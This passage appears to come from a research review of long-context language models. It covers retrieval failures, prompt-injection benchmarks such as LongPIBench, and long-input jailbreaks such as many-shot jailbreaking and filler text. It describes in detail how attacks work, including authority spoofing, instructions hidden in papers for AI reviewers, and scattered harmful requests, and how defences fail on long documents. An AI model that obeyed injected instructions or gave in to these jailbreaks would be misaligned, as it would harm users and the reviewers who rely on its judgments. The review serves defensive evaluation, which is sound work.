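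Dilution can't explain these losses, because masked tokens take no attention from the evidence. A more likely cause is the distance between the evidence and the question. Du and colleagues suggest that training leaves models with a positional bias, and a model that has rarely had to connect tokens so far apart may do it badly.

Distance doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. When Du and colleagues put the evidence right before the question and 30,000 blank spaces ahead of both, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. Their conclusion that length alone does harm is a little too strong, because in every test either the filler could draw attention or the evidence was far from the question. But the results do show that a model can have the evidence and still fail to use it.

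Commercial models held up better. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths and nothing on adding three numbers, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the maths. Claude's multiple-choice accuracy apparently fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, but guessing would give 25%, so the format of its answers may have caused the drop. Its results for two other tasks are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error. Du and colleagues didn't check whether the commercial models could recite the evidence, because these models sometimes refused to.

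One remedy is to have the model recite the relevant passages and then answer in a fresh prompt that contains only the recitation. At 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's maths accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to its 70.6% without filler. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on RULER's question-answering tasks. The method depends on an accurate recitation, which is harder to produce when the evidence is scattered over a million tokens than when it is all in one block.

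### Ten thousand documents in one input

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026) tested recall at around a million tokens. The model received a question and up to 10,000 short documents, and had to output the four-digit code of the document that best answered the question.

The documents were much harder to tell apart than a needle and the essays it is hidden in. Gollapudi and colleagues took 400 questions from each of three standard collections, MS MARCO, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. For each MS MARCO and HotpotQA question, they included the right document and 24 others that a search system had rated as similar to what the question asked for, giving 10,000 documents for each collection. They used only 8,607 for Natural Questions because its documents are longer. Smaller versions kept all 400 right documents and a random selection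 of the rest.

Their main model, BlockSearch, is built from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model with a native window of about 32,000 tokens. They trained it on sets of only 256 documents, and the largest test had about 40 times as many. BlockSearch processes each document separately and then lets the question attend to all of them. For comparison, they trained a conventional search system from the same small model, which turns each document and each question into a list of numbers and returns the document whose list is closest to the question's. This system never spreads attention over the whole collection, so that kind of dilution can't affect it.

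The table gives the share of questions for which each system picked the right document. "Shortlist" is a version of BlockSearch that discards most of the documents partway through.

| Documents | MS MARCO: BlockSearch | Shortlist | Search system | HotpotQA: BlockSearch | Shortlist | Search system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 96.0% | 95.5% | 97.0% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 74.5% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
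| 2,500 | 43.8% | 50.7% | 52.8% | 64.2% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 38.2% | 38.5% | 13.0% | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 18.8% | 20.2% | 0.5% | 78.5% | 79.5% |

On MS MARCO, BlockSearch matched the search system at 500 documents (about 45,000 tokens) but had collapsed by a million tokens. The search system also fell, from 95.5% to 20.2%, so most of the drop on MS MARCO must come from the added documents being hard to tell from the right one. The comparison is clearer on HotpotQA, where the search system still found 79.5% of the right documents at the largest size, while BlockSearch found almost none.

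Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with no training for this task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on MS MARCO. Gollapudi and colleagues cite this as evidence that the collapse isn't specific to their model, but it is weak evidence of dilution because the search system scored only 4 points higher. MSA-4B, a larger model trained for very long inputs, fell from 93.8% to 16.0%. Its developers had reported near-perfect scores on RULER's needle tests, so those scores were a poor guide to how it would do with thousands of similar documents.

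### How much of the collapse was dilution?

To find the cause, Gollapudi and colleagues took the layer in which BlockSearch settles on the first digit of its answer and split that layer's attention output into the part from the right document and the part from all the others. The right document's share was 0.91 with 500 documents, 0.19 with 2,500 and 0.01 with 10,000. The total output shrank by only 36%. The other documents' combined contribution was larger with 10,000 documents than with 500, so their values didn't cancel each other out.

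The researchers also checked whether individual attention heads still scored the right document highest. With 500 documents, at least one head in that layer did so for 98% of the questions. With 5,000, this fell to 33%, and the model named the right document for only 18.8%. So for some questions, a head ranked the right document first but the model failed to name it, as dilution predicts.

With 10,000 documents, the figure was down to 8%. Dilution can't account for that, because softmax never changes the order of the scores. At that size some wrong document outscored the right one in almost every head. (One row of the paper's results table puts this measure near 100% at every size, but the abstract and the detailed analysis both describe a decline.)

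The attempted fixes give a better idea of how much dilution mattered. Scalable-Softmax, which sharpens attention as the input grows, raised accuracy at the largest size from 0.2% to about 17% on MS MARCO and from 0.5% to 56.8% on HotpotQA. An added sink reached only 2.5% and 1.0%, respectively. The shortlist, which uses the model's own attention scores partway through to keep only 256 documents, did best. It came within 1.4 points of the search system on MS MARCO and HotpotQA, but on Natural Questions it reached 34.6%, against 39.6% for the search system.

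Cutting the collection to a shortlist of 256 documents removes both the competition for attention and the unfamiliar length, because BlockSearch was also trained with 256 documents. The shortlist results therefore can't separate dilution from the effect of length. The scaled softmax keeps every document, so its large gains are stronger evidence that dilution caused much of the collapse. Even with the scaled softmax, the right document got only 1.9% of the attention in the layer the researchers examined, up from 0.18%.

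LIMIT is a set of short biographies that conventional search systems handle badly. At about 1.7 million tokens, BlockSearch with both fixes scored 13.5% on it, compared with 2.9% for the search system. The same version of BlockSearch scored 50.1% with 46 biographies, so the fixes slowed the decline but did not stop it.

All the evidence about the mechanism comes from two small models, with one sample of questions at each size. Frontier models are far larger and have trained on much longer inputs, so their attention may not dilute as badly. An injected instruction may also be easier to pick out than the right answer among near-copies, because few ordinary documents address the model directly.

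### Scores in late 2026

Frontier models improved quickly in 2026 at combining passages. GraphWalks, a test from OpenAI, gives the model a long list of links between random codes and asks it to trace outward from one code, so no single passage contains the answer. On inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.0%, against 38.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4% for GPT-5.4, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, published in April. A longer GraphWalks input also contains a larger network to trace, as Chroma notes, so the scores don't show how much of the remaining error comes from length.

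Newer model documentation contains less information about recall. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, lists only one test under long context, ProgramBench. Developers may be moving from recall tests to complete tasks, which are closer to what customers want but make it harder to tell why a model failed.

In December, Subquadratic published scores for its own SubQ Savant and for models from several other companies. On AA-LCR, which requires reasoning across sets of documents averaging about 100,000 tokens, Savant scored 84.5%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 84.2%, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 82.2% and Google's Gemini Hydrogen 72.3%. Good results at that length are now common, but 100,000 tokens is only a tenth of a million-token window. Models that do well on AA-LCR can also score lower on other document work. On Fin-RATE, a set of financial tasks, Savant scored 52.2% and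 Sonnet 5.5 64.8%.

Subquadratic reports a score of 92.6% on RULER at four million tokens but gives no other model's score at that length for comparison. The score is an average over 13 tasks, eight of which are variants of the needle test. If Savant were perfect on those eight, it would have averaged about 81% on the other five, which cover tracing, aggregation and question answering. That would still be a strong result at this length. But the average doesn't show where the model lost points, and RULER has no equivalent of NoLiMa's questions, which share no words with the text needed to answer them.

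At ten million tokens there is even less to go on. Mirendil's November announcement gives no recall score for Fern at any length.

Independent testing lags behind the models. Mai and Attia set up their leaderboard at Stanford because developers were each publishing results on benchmarks they chose themselves, and they ran the same five tasks on every model. But their report dates from September 2025, two months after Chroma's. The newest commercial model in Gollapudi and colleagues' study is Gemini 3 Flash. For models from late 2026, the scores at a million tokens or more come from the companies that sell the models.

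Developers' results differ from independent ones mainly because the tests measure different things. Models have improved most at finding literal matches, and Subquadratic's score makes it plausible that this now works across millions of tokens. They have also improved a great deal at combining passages, at least when the links between passages are explicit, as in GraphWalks. NoLiMa at 128,000 tokens and the document study at a million suggest that models still get worse at matching by meaning and choosing among many similar passages as the input grows. Reasoning with irrelevant text present is the hardest ability to judge, because none of these tests isolates it at a million tokens. At 30,000 tokens, commercial models mostly lost little of it in 2025.

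## Does a longer input help an injected instruction succeed?

Models often fail to use relevant facts in a long input, but in tests so far they have mostly not missed an attacker's instruction. Models without special defences follow an injected instruction about as often in a text of several thousand words as in one of a few hundred. Length seems to matter more for defences, some of which work on short inputs and fail on long ones. These tests used inputs of tens of thousands of tokens at most, so applying the results to a million tokens is extrapolation.

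### Four tasks with long documents

Most benchmarks for prompt injection use texts of tens to a few hundred tokens. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, built one with documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. It covers four tasks, each with a goal for the attacker:

| Task | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|
| Review a scientific paper and rate it from 1 to 9 | A rating of 8 or 9 |
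| Decide from a CV whether an applicant is qualified | The answer "qualified" |
| Summarise an email thread and draft a reply | A link of the attacker's choice in the summary |
| Review a change to a program's code | Approval |

The first of these has already happened outside the laboratory. News reports in 2025 described authors who hid instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, using white or very small text.

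For each task, Liu and colleagues generated 100 documents with GPT-5, building the longer ones in stages to keep them coherent. They also collected real documents: papers rejected by a machine-learning conference, CVs from a job site, emails from the energy company Enron, and code changes from GitHub.

An attack counts as successful if the model's output meets the attacker's goal, but some outputs meet it by chance. GPT-4.1 approved 27% of the code changes without any attack, so every success rate needs a no-attack baseline.

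The benchmark has six handwritten attacks. The plain one states what the attacker wants. Three others each add a trick, such as formatting characters, a false sign that the task is over, or a command to disregard earlier instructions, and a fifth combines them. The sixth, authority spoofing, presents the instruction as a message from someone with power over the decision, such as a conference organiser or a senior engineer. Two more attacks use an algorithm with access to the model's parameters to keep adjusting the injected text until the model complies.

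### How often the attacks worked

The table shows results on the generated documents for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and GPT-4.1, the newer of the two commercial models in the main tests.

| Task | Llama: no attack | Llama: plain | Llama: authority | GPT-4.1: no attack | GPT-4.1: plain | GPT-4.1: authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 3% | 100% | 100% | 1% | 59% | 79% |
| CV screening | 7% | 100% | 100% | 5% | 18% | 98% |
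| Email summary | 0% | 21% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Code review | 13% | 34% | 87% | 27% | 30% | 86% |

A bare instruction was enough to control Llama's paper ratings and hiring decisions. With GPT-4.1, it worked on more than half of the papers but had almost no effect on emails or code. Authority spoofing worked on most documents in every task for both models.

The algorithm did only slightly better than authority spoofing. When it tailored the attack to each document, it succeeded against Llama on 81% of emails and 92% of code changes, compared with 70% and 87% for spoofing. With 100 documents per task, the margin of error can reach almost 10 points. In these tests, an attacker who can only write a convincing message is therefore nearly as dangerous as one who has the model's parameters.

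On real documents, authority spoofing succeeded on every paper, email thread and code change, but on only 42% of CVs. Without an attack, the rates were 2% for papers, 0% for email threads, 26% for code changes and 0% for CVs.

Liu and colleagues also tested two newer models with authority spoofing, averaging the results over the four tasks. Qwen3.5-9B, another small open model, did what the attacker wanted 98% of the time, compared with 10% without an attack. GPT-5.6 did so 61% of the time, compared with 8% without an attack. GPT-4.1 averaged 83%, so OpenAI's models have improved, but 61% is still very high for a handwritten attack.

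These results show that a long document doesn't protect a model from injection. Every document in the main tests is long, so the results can't show whether length helps the attacker.

### The same injection with more text around it

The cleanest comparison for undefended models comes from Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*. They took 694 questions, each with a short passage that contained the answer and an injection. They then had a model write more text on the same topic until the passages averaged 4,032 words, or roughly 5,400 tokens. Averaged over five kinds of attack, the success rate hardly changed:

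| Model | Short passage | Long passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.2% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.5% | 73.5% |

*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same on a question-answering task. Attacks succeeded 66% of the time in inputs of up to 4,000 words, 67% between 4,000 and 8,000, and 66% above 8,000. This comparison is less controlled because the questions differed between the groups, but it covers longer inputs. In tests on agents, *Divide and Inject* (2026) found that the average success rate peaked at 8,000 tokens of filler and was lower at 16,000.

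Liu and colleagues tested input length in their own experiment, which included six defences. They kept the injection fixed and gave the model either a paper's abstract alone, the abstract plus two random sections, or the full paper.

Three defences only change the prompt: a warning about instructions in the document, delimiters that mark where the document starts and ends, and a "sandwich" that repeats the user's request after the document. SecInfer has the model try several lines of reasoning. PromptLocate tries to find and delete the injected passage after a separate detector detects an injection. Meta-SecAlign 8B is Llama-3.1-8B with extra training to ignore instructions in documents.

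The last column of the table comes from the benchmark's main results.

| Defence | Abstract | Abstract and two sections | Full paper, as reported | Paper review in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Warning | 93% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Delimiters | 91% | 91% | 96% | 100% |
| Sandwich | 90% | 93% | 96% | 100% |
| SecInfer | 92% | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| PromptLocate | 13% | 19% | 45% | 56% |
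| Meta-SecAlign 8B | 0% | 2% | 78% | 100% |

The undefended model was already vulnerable when the input was only the abstract, so a longer input had little room to increase attack success. The large changes are in the last two rows, where Meta-SecAlign went from blocking every attack to letting most through, and attacks on PromptLocate succeeded more than three times as often.

There is a problem with the full-paper column, however. All seven of its figures equal the averages over the benchmark's four tasks, although the experiment was supposed to cover only paper review. If the two shorter conditions do cover only paper review, the right comparison is with the last column. Meta-SecAlign would then rise from 0% to 100% and PromptLocate from 13% to 56%, so the reported figures would understate the effect of length. (In the text, Liu and colleagues also give 74% for PromptLocate where their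 table has 45%.)

A small part of the rise may not be due to the attack. Meta-SecAlign rated 15% of the full papers 8 or 9 when they contained no injection, and Liu and colleagues don't report the corresponding rate for abstracts. But a baseline of 15% can't explain a rise to 78% or 100%.

### Which defences does length weaken?

Liu and colleagues also compare their benchmark, LongPIBench, with three older ones that use short inputs. Against the defences Meta-SecAlign, PromptLocate and SecInfer, attacks succeeded 0% or 1% of the time on all three older benchmarks, but averaged 78%, 45% and 91% success, respectively, on LongPIBench. The researchers conclude that short benchmarks overestimate how well defences work.

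That conclusion is probably right, but length is only part of the reason. SecInfer failed 92% of the time on abstracts alone, so something else about the benchmark, such as its tasks or attacks, must cause those failures. Liu and colleagues say they used the same combined attack throughout the comparison, but their LongPIBench figures match the results for authority spoofing, a stronger attack. The length experiment is better evidence, and it points to length as a factor for only two of the six defences.

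Results for Meta-SecAlign also vary widely between tasks. In LongPIBench, authority spoofing succeeded against it on 40% of emails and 71% of code changes. The undefended rates printed beside these, 97% and 94%, match those for Qwen3-8B in the main results. Meta-SecAlign was built from Llama, whose undefended rates were 70% and 87%. On real CVs, attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 42% with no defence, and Liu and colleagues don't explain the increase.

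Geng and colleagues tested the same defence, Meta-SecAlign, against the combined attack on inputs that mostly ran from 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. The attack succeeded 58% of the time on questions about research papers. It never succeeded on two summarising tasks, where it had succeeded 97% and 91% of the time against the undefended model. Meta-SecAlign can therefore work on long inputs, but whether it does depends on the task and the attack as well as the length.

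In LongPIBench, the prompt-based defences had already failed on abstracts, so any effect of length couldn't be seen. Phan and colleagues used weaker attacks and found that length did have an effect. On Llama-3.1-70B, lengthening the passage raised the attacks' success rate from 43% to 81% with one kind of warning and from 51% to 80% with another. With the sandwich defence, the rate fell slightly, from 29% to 25%. But when they planted two injections that matched the topic of the passage, the rate against the sandwich defence rose from 16% to 40%.

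### Does it matter where the injection is?

Liu and colleagues also placed the authority message near the front, in the middle and at the end of the documents.

| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| CV screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |

The difference is large for code review and small or uncertain elsewhere. Nearly all of it is between the front and the middle, so closeness to the end doesn't seem to explain it. The positions also differ in content; the middle of an email, for instance, was the middle of its attachment. The figures for the end exactly match Llama's main results, which suggests that the main tests put the injection there, in one of the better positions for the attacker.

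Other studies vary position together with another factor. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found that injections appended to the prompt succeeded 73.2% of the time and those inside the source document 57.0%, but a model may also be more likely to follow instructions in the prompt than in a document. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) found that when an agent works in several steps, injections at later steps succeed less often, partly because the agent may never read them.

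### Why isn't the instruction diluted away?

The plain instruction in the paper-review task is 11 words long, or about 0.15% of the text in a 10,000-token paper. Llama followed it every time, though we might expect attention dilution to make the model miss it.

One explanation is that instructions stand out in scientific papers because the papers contain so few of them. An injected instruction therefore has fewer close competitors for attention than the right document had among 10,000 similar ones.

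Geng and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. They gave a small model texts of thousands of tokens, told it to do whatever the text asked, and deleted the passages that drew the most attention. This removed 90% of the injected tokens on average, and 80% of the removed tokens were injected. The measurement is slightly artificial because the model was told to obey the text. But on one task they also tested the method without telling the model to obey, and deleting the most-attended passages still cut attack success from 63% to 10%. When the model was told to obey, the success rate after deletion was 4%.

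Attention alone doesn't explain why a model follows an injected instruction, because the model could attend to the instruction and still treat it as part of the document. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models infer the source of text mostly from its style, and much less from the tags that mark its source. They trained simple classifiers to identify the role a model assigns to each token from the model's internal state. In one conversation with correct tags, the classifiers gave text in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was still 85% when the whole conversation was placed inside tags for user messages.

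Role confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the classifiers measured the least confusion to 70% when they measured the most. So if a sentence sounds like a user's request, a model may treat it as one, however much other text the input contains. The classifiers were trained on sequences of at most 1,024 tokens, so it is unknown whether role confusion changes in long inputs.

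A longer input dilutes the user's real request too, by the same factor if the attention scores stay fixed. That fits the flat results for undefended models.

Phan and colleagues attribute the failure of the warnings to dilution, but that doesn't explain why a sandwich reminder, which is also a short piece of text in a growing input, held up against the same attacks. The obvious difference is position. At least one of the warnings comes before the document, so it gets further from the model's answer as the document grows, while the sandwich reminder comes after the document and stays close. A bias toward later text would explain both results, as well as why injections do worst at the front. It fits less well with the finding that injections work as well in the middle of a document as at the end.

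Meta-SecAlign may have a different weakness because it was trained on short inputs. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (*Meta-SecAlign*, 2025) trained the model on about 19,000 examples from a general collection of instructions. In the examples they show, the "document" is a few words long, such as the name of a dish, and the injection comes directly before or after it. A model trained this way has had little practice at ignoring an injected sentence in a 20-page paper.

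Position within the document is probably not the difficulty. Chen and colleagues tested the larger 70B version on 11,000 news articles with 2 to 10 injections in the middle of each, and attack success fell from 52.9% to 0%. But news articles are much shorter than scientific papers, so length could still be the difficulty.

Liu and colleagues mention position and dilution of the defence as possible causes and say their experiment can't separate them. Training on short inputs can't be the whole cause, because the warnings involve no training. It is the most plausible of the three for Meta-SecAlign, and retraining the model on long documents would test it directly, but none of these studies did that.

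### Injection or persuasion?

Authority spoofing complicates these results because the message gives false information as well as an instruction. A human reviewer who believed that the conference chair had already accepted a paper might also rate it highly, and we would call that reviewer deceived. On this view, LongPIBench partly measures how readily models accept false claims.

The criticism is partly justified, especially for GPT-4.1. The plain instruction had almost no effect on its email summaries and code reviews, while authority spoofing succeeded on 68% of the summaries and 86% of the reviews. But besides falsely claiming authority, the authority message for paper review is about 12 times as long as the plain instruction, repeats its demand and praises the paper. Liu and colleagues didn't test these features separately.

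The email task also has a scoring problem, because an attack counts as successful if the attacker's link appears in the summary. If an email claims to come from the IT department and stresses that a link is important, a faithful summary might well include the link, and so might a summary that warns the user about it.

The criticism is weaker for paper review. The plain instruction contains no claim about who wrote it, yet it raised the share of high ratings from 3% to 100% on Llama and from 1% to 59% on GPT-4.1. A careful reviewer would also be suspicious of a message from the conference chair inside a submitted paper, because it doesn't belong there. Ye and colleagues found that stating who wrote a text can change which role a model assigns to it, so a false claim of authority may work by making the text look like a legitimate instruction as well as by persuading the model.

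Persuasion also can't explain the results of the length experiment, because the message was the same in every condition and Meta-SecAlign never followed it when it came with only an abstract.

The distinction still matters for anyone building a defence. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIArena* that when the attacker's task matches the user's, an injection can simply be disinformation. If a user asks which software package to install, an attacker only has to state that a malicious one is the best. A defence that removes instructions would miss this claim, because catching it requires knowing that it is false.

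### Larger models and longer inputs

Six of the eight models in LongPIBench's main tests are open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and all tests of preventive defences use Llama-3.1-8B or Meta-SecAlign, a version of it. Liu and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to the stronger 70B version. Larger models seem to resist simple attacks better, but unevenly. In the *PISanitizer* tests, the combined attack succeeded against GPT-5 at most 1% of the time on four of six long-document tasks, 13% of the time on questions about research papers, and 68% of the time on code completion. None of these studies repeats the length experiment on a frontier model.

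The longest inputs are also at least ten times shorter than a full million-token window. Without defenses, injection success rates stayed flat from a few hundred words to more than 8,000. They may stay flat at much greater lengths if injected instructions stand out because little else in the input resembles them. But a million tokens of email or agent transcripts would contain many other requests, which could compete with the injected one for attention.

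Even if the success rate of each injection stays the same, a longer input gives attackers more chances. Suppose one document in a thousand contains an injection. A single 10,000-token document then has a 0.1% chance of containing one, while a million-token window filled with 100 such documents has about a 9.5% chance of containing at least one. An attacker who controls several documents can also repeat the instruction. *PISanitizer* reports that inserting three copies at random positions instead of one raised the success rate against an undefended Llama model from 66% to 82%.

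## Does a long input weaken a model's own refusals?

In a jailbreak, the harmful request comes from the user rather than from a hidden instruction, and the safeguard is the model's training to refuse it. Several groups have reported that this training works less well as inputs grow, but others found that refusals stayed the same or increased. The studies lengthened their inputs with different things (examples of bad behaviour, harmless prose, random tokens, or a long argument with the user), which explains part of the disagreement. Only one test used inputs longer than 200,000 tokens.

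### Many-shot jailbreaking

*Many-shot jailbreaking* (Anthropic, 2024) describes an attack that would not have fit in the 4,000-token windows of early 2023. The attacker writes a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real question at the end. The model still refuses after a handful of examples, but after hundreds it tends to follow the pattern and answer.

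Anil, Durmus and colleagues report in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that five examples in the prompt had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 consistently led it to give harmful answers. Harmful answers were still becoming more common at the longest inputs they tried, nearly 70,000 tokens.

They found that the attack follows a power law. If $P$ is the probability of the harmful answer after $n$ examples, then on average over many questions

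$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

$C$ measures the model's initial resistance, and $\alpha$ measures how quickly the examples reduce it. $K$ limits how high $P$ can rise. If $K$ is zero, $P$ approaches 1 as the number of examples grows. The table applies the formula to one question, with invented values of $K = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.5$.

| Examples | P when C = 8 | P when C = 16 |
|---|---|---|
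| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% |

Doubling $C$ makes a single example nearly useless, but an attacker can cancel the improvement by using four times as many examples. Safety training raised $C$ in Anthropic's models but left $\alpha$ about the same, even when the training included many-shot attacks with up to ten examples. If 256 examples take 70,000 tokens, a million-token window has room for about 3,600. Anil and colleagues didn't test that many, and the power law may not hold for that many.

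The likely explanation is in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input without changing its parameters. A model that has read twenty product reviews, each labelled positive or negative, can usually label the next one. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions. Larger models also learned faster from examples and needed fewer of them before they gave harmful answers. If the same mechanism produces both effects, it will be hard to train the attack away without damaging a useful ability.

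Changing the prompt worked better than training. Adding a warning before and after a 205-example attack cut its success rate from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals at the start cut it only to 54%. The warning was a tiny part of the input, so a short safety instruction can still work in a long prompt.

### Is it the examples or the length?

Adding examples also makes the input longer, so the power law can't show which of the two matters. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared inputs of equal length with different numbers of examples. They tested Llama and Qwen models on 50 harmful requests, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and found that the attacks' success depended mainly on length. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones. Repeating a single example also worked, as did meaningless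 placeholder text.

Two details weaken the conclusion that length is the main cause. First, the success rate peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. The early peak isn't a long-context effect, because it appears within two pages of text. Second, most of the tests put a hostile instruction ahead of the filler. With an ordinary instruction, the models mostly resisted until the input was close to its maximum length, so the filler may have strengthened a jailbreak that was already there.

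More recent evidence suggests the opposite. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) mixed harmful examples with harmless ones and used no hostile instruction. They tested four open models on 1,404 harmful requests, with up to 128 examples of at most 2,000 characters each, or very roughly 64,000 tokens in total at most.

When the researchers held the total number of examples constant and raised the harmful share, three of the models complied more often. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, rarely complied whatever the mix. They then kept the number of harmful examples the same and added harmless ones, which made the input longer. Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-4-31B complied less often, OLMo-3.1-32B showed no significant change, and GPT-OSS-20B complied very slightly more. If length were the main cause, all four should have complied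 more.

The two studies disagree even about Llama 3.1 models, possibly because of the hostile instruction or the source of the examples. Kim and colleagues took their examples from public collections, which developers may already have used in safety training, while Dai and Patel generated new answers with a model whose refusals had been removed. Kim and colleagues suggest that harmful examples may need to be unfamiliar to work. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones before instruction training, but more vulnerable to harmless ones afterwards.

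Training can also change how a model responds to harmless examples. Dai and Patel tested OLMo at three stages. After the first stage, which trained it to imitate good answers, harmless examples made it more likely to comply with a harmful request. This effect disappeared after the next stage, which trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones.

### Harmless text on the same topic

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models a harmful request followed by harmless text on the same topic, with no harmful examples or hostile instruction. They used 80 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and counted an attack as successful only if the model carried out the request.

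| Model | Success without filler | Success with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% |

The increase is large for Llama and Qwen, but about five requests out of 80 for Gemini. Mistral refused less often as the filler grew, but it also got worse at carrying out the requests, so attacks succeeded slightly less often.

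Shah and colleagues conclude that a model's refusals decline faster than its ability as the input grows. The Llama and Qwen results fit this conclusion, since the extra answers were good enough to count as harmful, but the Mistral results don't. The success rate also combines refusal and ability, because a model has to both agree to a harmful request and carry it out well enough to count.

Harmless filler wasn't always a stronger attack than many-shot examples. Many-shot examples succeeded 50% of the time against Gemini but only 12.5% of the time against Mistral, where asking directly worked far more often.

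The topic of the filler seemed to matter. On Llama, the only model in this comparison, unrelated web-page code had much less effect than text on the same topic as the harmful request. Shah and colleagues suggest that related text draws attention away from the request. That agrees with the mathematics of dilution, in which tokens that score close to the target compete with it most for attention. But the unrelated filler was code and the related filler was prose, which may explain some of the difference. Informative text on the topic may also make the harmful request look like ordinary study.

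The filler didn't have to be very long. The longest input Shah and colleagues report is 20,000 tokens. When they compared attacks of equal total cost, the best filler lengths ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens.

### Agents with up to 800,000 tokens of padding

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested agents on AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks and matching harmless ones, with simulated tools. They used the easiest version, which gives step-by-step instructions, so that any failures would come from the added text rather than the task's difficulty. In the main tests, they put random tokens after the task description.

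| Model | Window | Refusals without padding | Refusals with padding | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | About 5% | Nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | About 80% | 10% or 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Roughly 10–20% | Slightly lower, then a jump near the limit | Fell by 10 points |
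| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Very high | No lower at up to 150,000 tokens | Stable to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

Grok has two figures because its refusals fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but halved according to the results section. The fall is large either way, but it didn't make Grok more useful to an attacker, because its performance on both harmless and harmful tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 did better on harmful tasks with padding than without it, and only at up to 50,000 tokens.

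According to the abstract, models with windows of one to two million tokens also lost more than half of their performance by 100,000 tokens. That description fits Grok well, but GPT-4.1-nano declined more gradually, and its score on harmless tasks had halved by 200,000 tokens.

More refusals don't necessarily mean better safety either. An agent that has read 200,000 random tokens may decline a task because it can't make sense of the input, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the refusals had causes other than safety training. The hosting companies' filters may also have affected the results. In a small share of cases, the agent refused only after using a tool.

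GPT-4.1-nano was the only model tested near a full million-token window. It refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, but its performance had also dropped further. At 800,000 tokens, it did about equally poorly on harmful and harmless tasks.

### Harmful aims that the model has to infer

In the experiments above, the input states the harmful request outright. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split each request into two to four pieces and scattered them through the text of old books. No piece gave the whole aim and the final question was neutral, so the model had to work out the aim itself. As a control, they put the whole request in one place and asked the same question.

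The researchers tested 15 models on 100 requests with 0, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens of book text. They counted a response as safe unless an automated judge gave it the top score for harmfulness, so safe responses include partial help and failures to understand the question. The table shows the share of safe responses, averaged across the three ways of splitting the request.

| Model | Stated, no filler | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no filler | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
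|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100% | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% | 100% | 44% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 27% | 6% |
| Average of all 15 | 100% | 95% | 55% | 42% |

Splitting the request lowered the average by 45 points before any filler was added. Adding 64,000 tokens of filler lowered it by another 13, with almost all of that drop occurring by 16,000 tokens. OpenAI's two open models account for nearly half of the decline with length, while three of the 15 models were slightly or clearly safer with 64,000 tokens of filler than with none.

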